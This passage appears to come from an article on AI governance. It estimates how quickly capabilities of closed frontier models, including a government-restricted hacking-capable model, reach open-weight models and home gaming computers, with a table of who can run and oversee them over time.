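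Developers have managed a larger reduction before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had about 1.8 trillion weights. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion, slightly beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on a test of graduate-level science questions and in a ranking based on users' votes, just over a year later. A delay of one to two years before a given ability reaches home computers therefore seems a fair estimate. The upper end allows for the possibility that test scores overstate what the smaller models can do.

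| Time since a closed model first had the ability | Who can run an equally good model | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 3 to 7 months | Customers of the maker | The maker |
| From then until 1 to 2 years | Anyone who can rent or buy data-centre chips | Cloud companies and chip sellers |
| After 1 to 2 years | Anyone with a good gaming computer | Nobody |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the American government restricted access to it that month. By 4 November, less than five months later, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the index Raschka uses. That index measures general ability, but the government was worried about hacking. Going by Epoch AI's gap for hacking, an open-weight model would match Fable 5 in December 2026 or January 2027. On the estimate above, a gaming computer will be able to run a model as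 good as Fable 5 between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028. An authority that began licensing models of that level today could therefore expect the cost of hardware to keep them out of most homes for six to 18 months.
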